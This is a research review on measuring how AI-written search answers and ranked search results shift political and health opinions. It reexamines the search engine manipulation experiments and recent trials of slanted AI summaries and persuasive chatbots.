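# Measuring how synthesized answers influence opinion when they replace ranked search results

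## How a synthesized answer differs from a list of results, and what counts as influence

A web search engine takes a query, usually a few words, and returns a ranked list of pages that may answer it. For about three decades, searching the web meant getting such a list. Google now puts an AI-written passage, called the AI Overview, above its list for some queries, and chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT search the web for the user and reply in prose with links. Both produce a synthesized answer, which is a single piece of text that an AI system writes in reply to a query, usually from pages it has just looked up. An answer engine is any chatbot or search engine that produces synthesized answers.

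People ask these systems political questions, and Google reports more than two billion users for AI Overviews alone (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026, *Measuring Google AI Overviews*). Earlier experiments on ranked results found that the order of the links can shift the preferences of undecided voters. A synthesized answer has no such order, so any influence it has on opinion comes from what the text includes, stresses and leaves out, which is harder to measure.

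### One question through two systems

In *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026) tested Google's ranked results, AI Overviews and Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of Google's chatbot models, with questions such as whether immigration laws should be reformed.

Google's software matches the query against its index of the web, sorts the matching pages mainly by relevance and the authority of the source, and shows about ten titles with short excerpts. The user may open an advocacy group's page and a newspaper's, open only the top link, or skim the titles and leave. Few people go past the first page and many never get past the third result, so the order already matters a lot. But users still do the reading and draw their own conclusions, and disagreement between sources remains visible. Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Web Search in the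 Age of Generative AI*, took a set of everyday yes-or-no questions, not specifically political ones, and labelled each of Google's top ten results as affirmative, negative or mixed. All ten results had the same label in only 16% of queries.

An answer engine does most of its work before the user sees anything, beginning with rewriting the question. Google's guide for website owners calls this "query fan-out", in which the model generates several related queries and runs them at once. In Google's example, a question about a lawn full of weeds becomes searches for the best herbicides, chemical-free removal and prevention. For the immigration question, the extra queries might concern labour shortages or border crime, and that choice would slant both the sources retrieved and the answer built from them. ChatGPT works in a similar way. According to OpenAI's help page *Searching the web with ChatGPT*,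 it rewrites the question into targeted queries, reviews the first results and may then send more. It may also draw on user memory, meaning facts about the user stored from earlier conversations. A vegan in San Francisco who asks for nearby restaurants may get a search for vegan restaurants in San Francisco. A stored fact about someone's politics could affect the queries in the same way.

The system then chooses which pages to write from (retrieval covers both the searching and this choice). AI Overviews draw partly on sites that are missing from the list of results below them. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery ran 55,393 trending queries over 40 days in spring 2026 and found that 29.8% of the domains that AI Overviews cited did not appear in the first-page results for the same query. A reader who opened every link below the summary would still miss some of its sources.

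Last, the model writes the answer, which involves putting one argument first, selecting a statistic, and keeping or dropping a caveat. The answer may also open with a verdict. Grossman and colleagues found that 33.4% of AI Overviews on debate questions began with a yes or a no, compared with 5.6% of Gemini's answers, and they list immigration reform among the questions that drew a stance. Such an answer may still present both sides further down, but the reader sees the verdict first.

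An AI Overview still links to sources, but it shows only three unless the user asks for the rest. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, used a browser extension to hide AI Overviews from some users and leave them in place for others. On searches that triggered an overview, people clicked through to ordinary results 0.38 times per search when they could see it and 0.61 times when they could not. In a later summary, Agarwal and Sen reported that links inside AI Overviews accounted for about 8% of all clicks. Google's design is moving further away from links. Kerns (2026), in *Google finds another way to push Search users to AI Mode*, reported that some overviews now open fully expanded on desktop computers, with a box for follow-up questions, ahead of the links.

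### What there is to count

A ranked list is convenient to study because it consists of positions and addresses, which researchers can compare without judging what each page argues. They often use Jaccard similarity, the number of links two lists share divided by the number of distinct links across both. Two lists of ten with eight links in common have twelve distinct links and score 8/12, or 0.67. Rank-biased overlap also accounts for order. It takes the share of links that the lists have in common in the top one, the top two, the top three and so on, and averages those shares with weights that shrink at every step, so that agreement near the top counts most. In the version that Grossman and colleagues used, each weight is a tenth smaller than the one before.

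The same formulas work on an answer's citations, but the rest of the answer is prose. In *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models*, Damião, Almeida and colleagues (2026) put neutral election questions to four search engines and two chatbots before the European and American elections of 2024. They counted mentions of parties, politicians and issues in the search engines' links and headlines and in the full text of the chatbots' answers. That was a sensible choice, but the two counts are hard to compare because a headline has room for only a name or two, while an answer can name every party on the ballot. A count of names also does not measure tone.

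Omission is the hardest property to score. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery split AI Overviews into 98,020 single claims, compared each with the pages cited for it, and found that 11.0% lacked support. This method can't detect a strong argument that the answer left out, because it only checks claims that appear in the answer. To measure omission, a researcher needs a list, drawn from another source, of what the answer could have included.

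Answers also change from one run to the next, far more than lists do. Grossman and colleagues ran 100 queries twice at the same moment, from the same place and on the same type of device. The average Jaccard similarity between the two sets of sources was 0.78 for the ranked list, 0.66 for AI Overviews and 0.46 for Gemini. Different sources need not mean a different text, as *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), an audit of AI search on the forum site Reddit, found: identical queries often drew on substantially different sources while the wording stayed similar. (Grossman and colleagues, who compared answers to slightly reworded queries, did find that sources and wording tend to change together, with a correlation of 0.62 for AI Overviews.)

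Sometimes an answer engine's conclusion changes when the same question is asked again. Kirsten and colleagues asked five engines the same yes-or-no questions five minutes apart, with the models' randomness set to zero wherever the engine allowed it. Depending on the engine, 9% to 27% of the answers changed between yes, no and mixed. In one AI Overview, the answer to whether the Spanish province of Soria borders Navarre changed from no to yes.

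A single answer is one draw from a distribution, so a screenshot of one proves very little. The number of draws needed depends on how close the leading options are. *Ask Again* (Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer, 2026) analysed 60,000 responses in which engines list items and found that two answers to the same prompt put a different item first 32% of the time. Seven or eight runs were enough to identify a clear favourite, but when two items were nearly level, 25 runs identified the leader only 60% of the time. An answer engine with a faint lean on immigration is more like the near tie, so a study with a small budget may not be able to collect enough runs to detect the lean.

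### Exposure, slant and effect

"Influence" covers three quantities that researchers have to measure in different ways. Exposure is how often people receive a synthesized answer on the subject. Slant is how far those answers lean towards one side, relative to a stated baseline. Effect is how much one answer changes the opinion of the person who reads it. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) use only two steps, taken from the political scientist John Zaller, in which a voter must receive a message before accepting it. They rightly criticize most research on AI persuasion for looking only at acceptance. Two steps are enough for a campaign, which knows which way its own message leans, but researchers studying an answer engine also have to find out which way its answers lean.

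Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10% of voters ask an answer engine about a referendum, that 60 of every 100 answers lean towards yes and 40 towards no, and that each answer moves 5% of its readers to its own side. Multiplying exposure, slant and effect gives a net movement towards yes of 0.10 × (0.60 − 0.40) × 5%, or one voter in a thousand. If any of the three is zero, so is the net movement. The formula is crude because it treats people who ask as no more persuadable than people who don't, and because it lets opposite leans cancel. A system that pushed left-wing users left and right-wing users right could score zero even though it polarized them. This is plausible when systems remember their users. Hagar (2026), in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, found that a stored note identifying the user as a Republican shifted AI models' choice of sources to the right.

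Researchers can study exposure and slant with an audit, a systematic test of a system from outside. The auditor sends chosen inputs, often through simulated users (automated accounts or browser profiles that stand in for a certain kind of person), and records the output. This shows which queries bring up a synthesized answer and which way the answers lean. Measuring exposure also requires surveys or browsing records, because an audit can't show how many people type a given query. As Hagar explains, answer engines are harder to audit than ranked lists because their output varies between runs, developers usually hide their instructions to the model, and user memory can alter the answer without the auditor knowing.

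An audit does not measure effects on readers, though. Damião and colleagues found that search engines mentioned far-right parties and politicians before the European elections more often than polls, past results or media coverage would predict. This is evidence of slant, but the data cannot show whether any voter noticed or cared. Measuring the effect on readers takes a randomized trial, but the researchers normally choose the text, so a trial does not establish what search systems actually tell people. Demonstrating that an answer engine influences opinion therefore requires an audit and a trial on the same subject, preferably using the same answers.

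### How a trial measures an effect

Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 people mock results pages on debated health topics. They randomly assigned each person a page with an AI summary that stressed benefits, one that stressed harms, or no summary. The people who saw no summary were the control group, used to estimate what the others would have thought without one. People who rely on AI summaries in daily life probably differ from people who scroll past them in age, politics and trust in technology, and those differences could explain any gap in opinion between them. Random assignment balances such differences across the groups, apart from chance variation, so a gap too large to be chance can be attributed to the summary.

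Readers of the benefit-framed summary scored 0.375 points higher on the attitude scale than the control group. Whether that is a large difference depends on how much opinions vary to begin with. The standard deviation (SD) measures this spread. It is roughly a person's typical distance from the average, and here it is about 1.48 points. Dividing 0.375 by 1.48 gives an effect of about 0.25 SD, which we can compare with results from studies that use other scales. If opinions follow a bell curve, a shift of that size moves a person from the middle of the control group to about its 60th percentile.

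Other studies report changes in support in percentage points. A rise from 40% to 53% is 13 percentage points, but it is also an increase of nearly a third, which sounds larger. Chen and colleagues found an effect of roughly 13 percentage points on support for one policy, in-state college tuition for illegal immigrants, after people talked with a chatbot instructed to argue for it. On an index of three immigration questions with five-point answers, the same conversations produced a shift of 0.363 points. There is no fixed conversion between the two units, because the change in percentage points depends on how many people are close to the line between support and opposition. If opinions follow a bell curve, a shift of 0.25 standard deviations adds about 10 percentage points when half the public is already in favour, and about 3 when only 5% are.

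What the control group sees matters as much as the unit. In the trial by Xu, Dash and colleagues, the control group saw ordinary results without a summary, so the figure measures the effect of adding an answer to a list. Chen and colleagues showed their control group an unrelated video, so their figure compares a persuasive chatbot with no information on the subject. The summary trial is much closer to the case of search, but it didn't test an answer without the list.

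### Influence and manipulation

An accurate answer can change minds too. Someone who learns from an AI Overview what a bill contains may turn against it, and a trial would record that change the same way it records a change caused by a false claim. A measured effect therefore does not show that anything went wrong.

In the Google DeepMind study *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) distinguish rational persuasion from manipulation by the process used to influence people. Rational persuasion offers facts, reasons and evidence and leaves people free to weigh them. Manipulation bypasses or weakens their ability to reason, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting information. In nine experiments with 10,101 people, the researchers counted manipulative cues in the model's text and separately measured whether participants changed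 their beliefs or behaviour. The frequency of the cues did not consistently predict the change, so manipulative cues and large effects are poor evidence of each other.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the distinction as contentious in practice, and *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) discusses problems with two popular tests for manipulation. The first test is whether the influence is hidden, but many philosophers think manipulation can happen in the open. Applied to search, this test also seems too broad, because users never see the rewritten queries or discarded pages behind even a fair answer. The second test is whether the influence bypasses reason. Critics object that it misses real cases of manipulation. It also has trouble with testimony, which people often accept without conscious reasoning and which hardly anyone would call manipulative. A user who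 accepts an AI Overview without question is in much the same position as someone who believes a witness.

*The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) raises the question of how to judge influence when no identifiable human intention explains it. If an answer on immigration leans one way because of the pages the system happened to retrieve, there may be no manipulator, but researchers can still measure the answer's slant and its effect on readers.

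## What the ranking experiments found and how to read their figures

Much of the evidence on how search changes opinions comes from experiments in which everyone can open the same pages and only the order of the links differs. The psychologist Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson published the five best-known experiments in 2015, and Epstein (2023) reprinted them for a US Senate committee in *America's Digital Shield*. The pair tested 4,556 undecided voters in the United States and India and concluded that biased rankings can shift voting preferences "by 20% or more", which they named the search engine manipulation effect (SEME). The effect is real, but the percentages are relative increases in a candidate's supporters. The same shift in percentage points, the unit other persuasion studies use, would be about half as large, or a third as large in a race between three candidates.

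### Five experiments with a mock search engine

For each of the first three experiments, Epstein and Robertson recruited 102 people in San Diego and asked them to choose between Julia Gillard and Tony Abbott, who had competed to be prime minister of Australia in 2010. They wanted candidates Americans had no opinion about, and participants rated their familiarity with the two at only 1.4 on a scale from 1 to 10.

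Participants read short biographies, rated both candidates and said whom they would vote for. They then had up to 15 minutes to research the candidates using Kadoodle, a mock search engine that offered 30 real search results, six to a page. Afterwards they answered the same questions.

Independent raters had scored every web page for how strongly it favoured either candidate. One group saw the results sorted from the most pro-Gillard page to the most pro-Abbott page, another saw the reverse, and a control group saw an order that favoured neither. All three groups could open the same pages, but people clicked mostly on the top results, as they do on real search engines, so those who saw the pro-Gillard ranking mainly read pages in her favour.

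Six results in a row for the same candidate look suspicious, and a quarter of the people who saw a biased ranking in the first experiment noticed. In the second experiment the researchers therefore masked the bias by swapping the fourth result with the 27th, which put one page for the opponent on the first screen. In the third they swapped the third result with the 28th, and nobody showed any awareness of the bias. (Epstein and Robertson acknowledge that they probably undercounted the people who noticed. To avoid suggesting the answer, they asked only whether anything about the rankings had "bothered" people.)

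The fourth experiment repeated the third online with 2,100 people from all 50 US states. It is much more informative than the San Diego experiments, which had only 34 people in each group. In the first San Diego experiment, Gillard gained 14 votes when the ranking favoured her, while Abbott gained one when it favoured him.

The fifth experiment took place in India during the 2014 national election. The participants were 2,150 undecided, English-speaking voters who had not yet voted. Each saw rankings that favoured Rahul Gandhi, Arvind Kejriwal or Narendra Modi. They knew these politicians well, with average familiarity ratings between 7.7 and 8.5. This experiment was the closest in the series to a field study, although participants still searched on Kadoodle and reported how they intended to vote instead of casting a vote. It also had no control group with a neutral ranking.

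The table covers everyone who saw a biased ranking.

| Experiment | People | Backed the favoured candidate, before and after | Relative increase | Percentage points | Showed no awareness of bias |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. San Diego, no mask | 68 | 31, then 46 | 48.4% | 22.1 | 75% |
| 2. San Diego, light mask | 68 | 30, then 49 | 63.3% | 27.9 | 85% |
| 3. San Diego, stronger mask | 68 | 30, then 41 | 36.7% | 16.2 | 100% |
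| 4. US online, stronger mask | 1,400 | 701, then 961 | 37.1% | 18.6 | 91.4% |
| 5. India, during the election | 2,150 | 728, then 805 | 10.6% | 3.6 | 99.5% |

### Converting "vote manipulation power"

The relative increase is what Epstein and Robertson call vote manipulation power (VMP):

VMP = (x′ − x) / x

Here x is the number of people in all the biased-ranking groups who backed the favoured candidate before searching, and x′ is the number afterwards. In the fourth experiment, VMP was (961 − 701) / 701, or 37.1%. But the 260 extra supporters were only 18.6% of the 1,400 people in those groups, where support for the favoured candidate rose from 50.1% to 68.6%.

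VMP can be converted into percentage points by multiplying it by the share of people who backed the favoured candidate at the start. That share is a half in an even race between two candidates and a third in an even race between three. The same gain in percentage points produces a larger VMP when the starting share is smaller. In India, Gandhi and Modi each gained about 4 percentage points from the rankings that favoured them. Gandhi started with 115 supporters in the relevant group and Modi with 430, so the gain was a 25% increase for Gandhi and a 7% increase for Modi.

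VMP can exceed 100%. In *Watching the watchers*, a critique for the organisation AlgorithmWatch, the computer scientist Katharina Zweig imagines three groups of 600 people in which each candidate starts with 200 votes and the favoured one ends with 420. VMP is then 110%, although only 37% of the people have switched to the favoured candidate.

Zweig also objects that VMP ignores the control group and adds up shifts towards different candidates, although a real manipulator would favour only one. These objections matter less in the fourth experiment, because the control group's drift accounts for almost all of the difference between the candidates. Gillard gained 24.6 points when the ranking favoured her and Abbott gained 12.6 when it favoured him, but the control group also moved 6.3 points towards Gillard. Subtracting this drift from Gillard's gain and adding it to Abbott's gives 18.3 and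 18.9 points, so 18.6 points is a fair estimate of how much a biased ranking shifted these participants compared with a balanced one. The Indian data don't allow this correction. They support little more than Zweig's reading that the rankings shifted 2% to 4% of all participants, depending on the candidate.

In India the VMP was only 10.6%, below the claimed "20% or more". Epstein and Robertson raise it to 19.8% by removing 56 people who had backed the favoured candidate and then abandoned him after searching, which lowers x from 728 to 672 and leaves x′ at 805. They argue that a search company could identify such voters in advance and not show them the biased ranking. But removing only the people who turned away from the favoured candidate would produce a positive effect in almost any data, even if the ranking had no influence, so the 19.8% isn't good evidence for the "20% or more" claim.

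Epstein also often cites shifts of up to 80% in some groups. The 80% figure comes from moderate Republicans in the fourth experiment (Zweig mistakenly traces it to India). It is among the highest results from many overlapping subgroups, and the width of its confidence interval implies that x was only about 20 people. Some subgroup of that size would probably score far above the average by chance. *The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)*, a 2025 paper from Epstein's group, says the 2015 study showed that biased results can shift between 20% and 80% of undecided voters. The paper misreports a relative increase as a share of voters and presents one small subgroup's result as the top of a general range.

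The effect in a later set of experiments can be compared with other persuasion research. *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?* (Epstein and Li, 2024) used the same design on 1,137 Americans who said they had no strong beliefs about the topic. The number of people who held the favoured view rose by 25.0% for artificial intelligence, 30.9% for fracking and 17.8% for whether people are born gay or choose to be. In the AI experiment, supporters rose from 124 to 155 out of 246, a gain of 12.6 percentage points. On an 11-point scale, the average preference for the favoured view rose by 0.96 points against a standard deviation of 3.0, or about 0.32 SD.

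The figures 25%, 12.6 points and 0.32 SD all describe the same experiment. Its effect is similar to the 13 points that Chen and colleagues found with persuasive chatbots on tuition for immigrants, and a little above the 0.25 SD that Xu, Dash and colleagues found with AI summaries on health. These comparisons are rough, partly because people without strong beliefs should be easier to move. Still, comparing the 25% with the chatbots' 13 points would wrongly suggest that ranked results are twice as persuasive.

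### Replication, warnings and alternated rankings

Epstein, Robertson and colleagues (2017), in *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)*, repeated the experiment just before the 2015 British election, with David Cameron and Ed Miliband as the candidates. They recruited 3,600 people in 39 countries, though 86% were American. In the group of 1,200 who saw no warning, VMP was 39.0%, close to the 37.1% of the earlier online experiment. *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)* (2022) reports a VMP of 44.1% from a separate run of the standard design.

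The other 2,400 people in the British experiments saw warnings. A banner saying that the ranking favoured a named candidate reduced VMP to 22.1%. When the researchers also labelled each link to show whom it favoured, VMP fell to 13.8%. If the candidates started level, support for the favoured candidate would rise by about 20 percentage points without a warning, 11 with the banner, and still 7 with the banner and labels. The labels seem to have worked by helping people find results favouring the other candidate, since clicks rose around the 16th result, where the list switched from one candidate to the other.

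Noticing the bias without a warning did not protect people. In the group that received no warnings, 8.1% showed awareness of the bias, and their VMP was 67.9%, compared with 36.8% for the rest of the group. Epstein and Robertson saw a similar pattern in 2015 and suggested that people trust search rankings so much that they take a visible bias as confirmation that the favoured candidate is better. That is possible, but the experiment did not assign people to notice the bias. Only a few dozen did, and they may have paid more attention to the results than the others.

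Epstein and colleagues found the smallest shift when results alternated between the candidates, and they concluded that only an "equal-time rule" eliminates the effect. This is nearly true by definition, because an alternating list has no favoured candidate. Opinion can still move when the ranking is balanced. In the US online experiment, the control group saw a ranking that favoured neither candidate and still moved 6.3 points towards Gillard, perhaps because the pages in her favour were more convincing.

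### Does the order matter, or what people read?

In all these experiments, a biased ranking filled the first page mostly or entirely with one side's material. This could have changed minds in two ways. One is an order effect, in which people give more weight to what they read first, even if they later read the other side. The other is an exposure effect, in which people adopt the majority view among the pages they read, so ranking matters only because it determines which pages those are. The difference matters for synthesized answers because they have no ranked links but do contain a mix of viewpoints.

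In *This Is Not What We Ordered*, Draws, Tintarev and colleagues (2021) tried to separate the two. They showed 364 people with mild opinions one page of ten search results on a question such as whether zoos should exist or whether obesity is a disease. Five results supported the claim and five opposed it, and people had to spend at least two minutes on the page. Only the order varied, from well mixed to every result on one side ranked above every result on the other. The researchers published their hypotheses and analysis plan in advance.

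After the search, 70% of people had changed their opinion by at least one point on a seven-point scale, but the average size of the change did not differ detectably between the rankings. The Bayes factor was 8.56, which means the data were 8.56 times as likely if the ranking had no influence on the size of the change as if it had some.

This result is much weaker evidence against order effects than it looks, because the main test used the absolute size of each change. A move from neutral to support counted the same as a move from neutral to opposition. A biased ranking could therefore push people towards the side it favoured without making their changes any larger on average, and the test would miss it. The researchers had planned to use signed changes but dropped them because half the rankings favoured each side and the scores could have cancelled out. Counting every move towards the favoured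 side as positive would have solved that problem.

In an unplanned analysis, Draws and colleagues looked at the direction in which opinions moved. Under the most biased rankings, people whose list began with supporting pages moved 0.50 points towards support, and people whose list began with opposing pages moved 0.17 points towards opposition. The difference between the groups had a p-value of 0.01, which misses the threshold of 0.006 set for the planned tests, so it is only suggestive. But it agrees with Epstein's results, and it is not tiny, at about half the standard deviation of the changes.

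Their click data suggest how such a shift comes about. Under the same rankings, 74% of the pages people opened were supportive when the supporting pages came first, compared with 32% when the opposing pages did. Across the whole study, the share of supporting pages people opened had a correlation of 0.34 with their change in attitude. Among the 77 people who opened equally many pages from both sides, the side favoured by the ranking made no detectable difference to attitude change. An exposure effect would predict this, but 77 people are too few to rule out a modest order effect.

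The correlation alone doesn't prove causation, because people chose which pages to open, and someone who was warming to zoos may have looked for more arguments in their favour. But people's opinions before the search didn't predict which pages they opened, which makes this explanation less likely. The most plausible interpretation is that rank influences opinion mainly by affecting what people read.

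Other studies mostly agree with these findings. *Measuring and Addressing Indexical Bias in Information Retrieval* (2024) randomly assigned people to see up to ten results in either the most or the least biased order. The bias predicted the change in opinion only among people who clicked through to articles. *Query Smarter, Trust Better?* (2025) reviews work on factual questions, which found that people were less likely to answer correctly when the mix of results leaned towards false information and more likely when it leaned towards the truth.

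*First Impressions* (2026), a study of product ratings, provides some evidence on the other side. People saw both an AI summary and a set of user reviews. The summary affected their ratings more when it came before the reviews than after them, while the reviews had the same influence in either position. So order can change how much a summary influences people even when they see both texts.

Rankings seem to influence people less when they have already made up their minds. *Explaining Search Result Stances to Opinionated People* (2023) reports no convincing effect of ranking bias on strongly opinionated users, but its analysis also used absolute changes, so it could have missed a shift in direction. In *Navigating the Thin Line* (2024), another study of opinionated users, 19% abandoned the search. The researchers suspect a backfire effect, in which opposing material hardens people's views,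 but quitting a search is weak evidence of that. The topic matters too. In *From SERPs to Sound* (2026), Wang, He and colleagues built result pages by the same method as Draws and colleagues and combined them with AI overviews and AI-generated podcasts. Attitudes changed more on questions such as the safety of phone radiation than on abortion, immigration or gun control.

### From the laboratory to an election

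Epstein and Robertson themselves raised one of the main objections, that Americans have no reason to care who governs Australia. Familiarity with the candidates weakens the effect. In their US online experiment, VMP was 38.7% among people who knew little about the candidates and 19.3% among the few who reported knowing more. They ran the Indian experiment to test whether the effect would survive a real campaign. It did, but at 3.6 percentage points instead of 18.6. The two experiments also differed in country and number of candidates, so familiarity may not explain the whole drop. The Indian figure is still the better starting point for estimating the effect in a real election.

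The rankings were also more one-sided than most real ones. For the British experiment, the researchers kept only the 15 pages that most strongly favoured each candidate, sorted them by how partisan they were, and did not let participants change the query. Real results pages usually contain some disagreement, as Kirsten and colleagues found for everyday questions. Epstein and Robertson still found an effect when they masked the bias by placing a page that favoured the opponent third. But a first screen on which five of the six results favour the same candidate is still extreme, and a milder bias would presumably have a smaller effect.

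Participants in the 2015 experiments did a single search and stated their preferences right after it, so the results don't show how long a shift lasts. Epstein and Robertson concede that the change may be temporary, since laboratory effects on attitudes sometimes last only hours. But they argue that real voters would see a biased ranking repeatedly over weeks or months, and they speculate that this would make the shift both stable and larger. Epstein's group later studied repeated exposure in *The “multiple exposure effect” (MEE)* (2025).

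The most contested step is from these experiments to election results. Epstein and Robertson estimate the largest winning margin that a search company could overturn in a two-person race as

W = i × u × VMP

where i is the proportion of voters with internet access and u is the proportion of those who are undecided. With 80% online, 10% of them undecided and a VMP of 25%, W is 2% of the vote.

Zweig rejects the formula because Epstein and Robertson describe VMP here as the proportion of undecided voters who can be swayed. That description is wrong by a factor of two in an even race. The formula still gives the right margin, because each voter who switches takes a vote from one candidate and adds one to the other. In the example, the undecided voters who are online make up 8% of the electorate, 4% for each candidate. A 25% increase in one candidate's supporters among them moves 1% of the electorate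 to that candidate and creates a margin of 2%.

A bigger problem is that the formula counts everyone with internet access, whether or not they ever search for the candidates, and assumes that all of them see a strongly biased ranking. Setting exposure and slant to their maximum is legitimate for an upper limit, which W is meant to be, but it doesn't show what happens in an ordinary election. The limit also depends heavily on the assumed effect. If the 3.6-point effect from India applied to the same 8% of the electorate, it would move about 0.3% of all votes and change the winning margin by at most 0.6 points, which could still decide a very close race.

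Epstein has since presented such possibilities as likely facts. In an essay on the site ProMarket, he writes that Google has "likely been determining" the outcomes of upwards of 25% of the world's national elections. The 2015 paper gives a similar number, but as the share of national elections won by margins under 3%, which are close enough for a determined manipulator to have a chance of changing the outcome.

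Epstein also estimated that biased results might have shifted between 2.6 and 10.4 million votes in the 2016 US election. President Trump turned this into a claim that Google had manipulated up to 16 million votes, which *Donald Trump wrong on Google manipulating election results* (Kruzel, 2019) examined for the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Epstein's team had recorded the searches of 95 people, 21 of them undecided, over 25 days and asked online workers to rate the results for bias. The team discarded the searches of Gmail users, whose results looked less biased, reasoning that Google might have identified them and shown them neutral results. Nicholas Diakopoulos, who studies algorithms and the media at Northwestern University, told Kruzel that the paper did not explain its calculation well enough for anyone to judge it. Epstein objected to Trump's version and denied having said that Google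 deliberately manipulated the election, but did not answer a question about the formula behind his estimate.

Google told Kruzel that it had "never re-ranked or altered search results to manipulate political sentiment". Amit Singhal, from Google's search team, had issued a similar denial after an earlier article by Epstein, according to the Center for Data Innovation. Both denials concern intent, but Epstein and Robertson argued that ordinary ranking, which rewards popular sites, could lift one candidate above another and win votes without anyone at the company intending it. Only an audit of the results voters see could show whether this happens.

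## Experiments in which people read one answer

People who see a biased ranking still choose which pages to open, and that choice seems to produce much of the effect on their opinions. A synthesized answer leaves them less to choose, because the system has already picked the arguments and combined them into one text. The experiments so far show that one slanted answer can shift attitudes by about a quarter of a standard deviation, at least for a few minutes. None of the studies reviewed here compares an answer with a ranking that has the same slant, so they don't show whether answers are more persuasive than rankings.

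The experiments also measure different outcomes: knowledge (whether people can tell true statements from false ones), attitude (how they rate a policy or a candidate), and vote choice (which option they would pick). One of these can change without the others. In one experiment below, a chatbot raised voters' quiz scores but had no clear effect on their votes. In another, a few sentences changed people's votes without clearly changing how they rated the candidates.

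### A slanted answer against none

Epstein's group ran the earliest of these experiments, before ChatGPT existed. *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)* describes three, with a total of 1,736 Americans. The first two again used the mock search engine Kadoodle and the contest between Gillard and Abbott, but added a box of text above the results, similar to the short extracts Google began showing in 2014. The text was crude, calling one politician "the better candidate" and quoting a jab at the other.

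In the first experiment, 421 people saw a biased ranking, and about half of them also saw a box that favoured the same candidate. Vote manipulation power (VMP), the relative increase in a candidate's supporters, was 44.1% without the box and 48.7% with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the box did reduce the average number of results people opened, from 4.25 to 3.35.

The second experiment isolated the effect of the box. All 177 participants saw results that alternated between the candidates, and 119 of them also saw a biased box a few sentences long. The VMP among those 119 was 38.6%. If the candidates started with equal support, the favored candidate gained about 19 percentage points.

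The third experiment removed the search results. Its 1,138 participants questioned a simulated voice assistant about Scott Morrison and Bill Shorten, the main candidates in Australia's 2019 election. The researchers wrote each answer once and swapped the names, so that neither candidate could benefit from having better arguments. Some participants heard that Morrison wanted closer ties with the United States while Shorten wanted more trade with Russia and China, and others heard the reverse.

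| What people saw or heard | People | VMP | Percentage points, if the candidates started level | SD effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biased ranking | 208 | 44.1% | 22 | 0.56 |
| Biased ranking and matching box | 213 | 48.7% | 24 | 0.55 |
| Balanced ranking and biased box | 119 | 38.6% | 19 | 0.26 |
| One biased voice answer | 142 | 43.8% | 22 | 0.42 |
| Four biased voice answers | 153 | 59.5% | 30 | 0.93 |
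| Six biased voice answers | 145 | 65.8% | 33 | 1.04 |

The SD effects come from an 11-point scale on which people rated how strongly they preferred one candidate. On VMP, the box's effect looks almost as large as the biased ranking's, but on the scale it is less than half as large. The ranking moved the average preference by 1.96 points and the box by 0.89. This is probably because people who know nothing about two candidates are near the middle of the scale, where a small shift is enough to change which one they would pick. The box seems to have changed many votes without creating strong preferences, and those votes would probably be easy to change back.

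Almost any information should be persuasive under these conditions, because participants knew only what was in a short biography and the voice groups had no other source to check. In the ranking experiments, the effect was much smaller among Indian voters who knew the candidates well, and there is no reason to think the effect of answers would be different.

The paper argues that noticing bias protects people from a single biased answer but not from a biased ranking. In the box experiment, VMP was 12.5% among the 23 people who noticed the bias and 44.4% among the rest. Among people who heard four voice answers, it was 21.7% for those who noticed and 75.0% for the rest. But among people who heard six, it was 63.3% for the 59 who noticed and 67.4% for the rest. This group had the most people who noticed but showed little sign of protection, so the argument needs better evidence.

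Xu, Dash and colleagues found shifts of about 0.25 SD after people read AI summaries on health. Their trial is a cleaner test and much closer to a modern results page. Each page showed twelve mock results about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Four results stressed benefits, four stressed harms and four were neutral, in random order. OpenAI's GPT-4o summarized those results in 100 words, with an instruction to emphasize only the benefits or only the harms. Everything in the summary was therefore also available to the control group in the list. The summary influenced people through selection and emphasis, although it may also have delivered points they would have skipped further down the list.

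The harm-framed summary lowered attitudes by 0.27 standard deviations, about as much as the benefit-framed one raised them. The two groups were given the same twelve results, but their attitudes ended up about half a standard deviation apart.

Effects on other outcomes were weaker. The harm-framed summary shifted people's own intentions, such as whether to drink raw milk, by 0.21 SD, and their support for related policies by 0.23 SD. The benefit-framed summary shifted these by 0.09 and 0.04 SD, which could be due to chance. The difference between the two summaries' effects on policy support could also be due to chance, so the trial can't establish that harm framing changes policy views more than benefit framing does.

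Xu and colleagues also moved the summary to the middle of the page for half of its readers. From their figures, a summary in the middle shifted attitudes by about 0.2 SD and one at the top by 0.3 to 0.35 SD. Placement made no detectable difference to intentions or policy support. Most of the effect on attitudes therefore did not depend on the top position, so Google could move its AI Overviews down the page and still influence readers.

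The trial's weak point is that participants did little. They looked at a static page with links they could not open, on a topic the researchers had chosen, and the median participant finished the study in under five minutes. Someone who wants to know whether raw milk is safe might read more of the list, or only the summary.

*AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026) extends this work to interactive AI search about ranked-choice voting, in which voters list candidates in order of preference. The researchers randomly assigned people to an AI whose search results favoured or opposed the system, and which wrote in either a neutral or a sycophantic (flattering) tone. The slant of the results strongly affected attitudes, and sycophancy had a smaller effect of its own. Both effects were weaker among people who had come across ranked-choice voting before. A real answer engine's search results could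 slant its answers in the same way, without anyone telling it to argue for a side.

The two trials disagree about the role of trust in AI. Xu and colleagues found that summaries tended to have more influence on people who trusted AI, while the ranked-choice trial found that people who already trusted AI were less susceptible to slanted information. This may be partly because Xu and colleagues asked about trust after people had seen the page, so the summary could have affected their answers. The ranked-choice trial also found that people were more susceptible if they held "machine heuristic" beliefs, roughly the assumption that machines are more objective than humans. A general question about trust may be too vague to identify the people most at risk.

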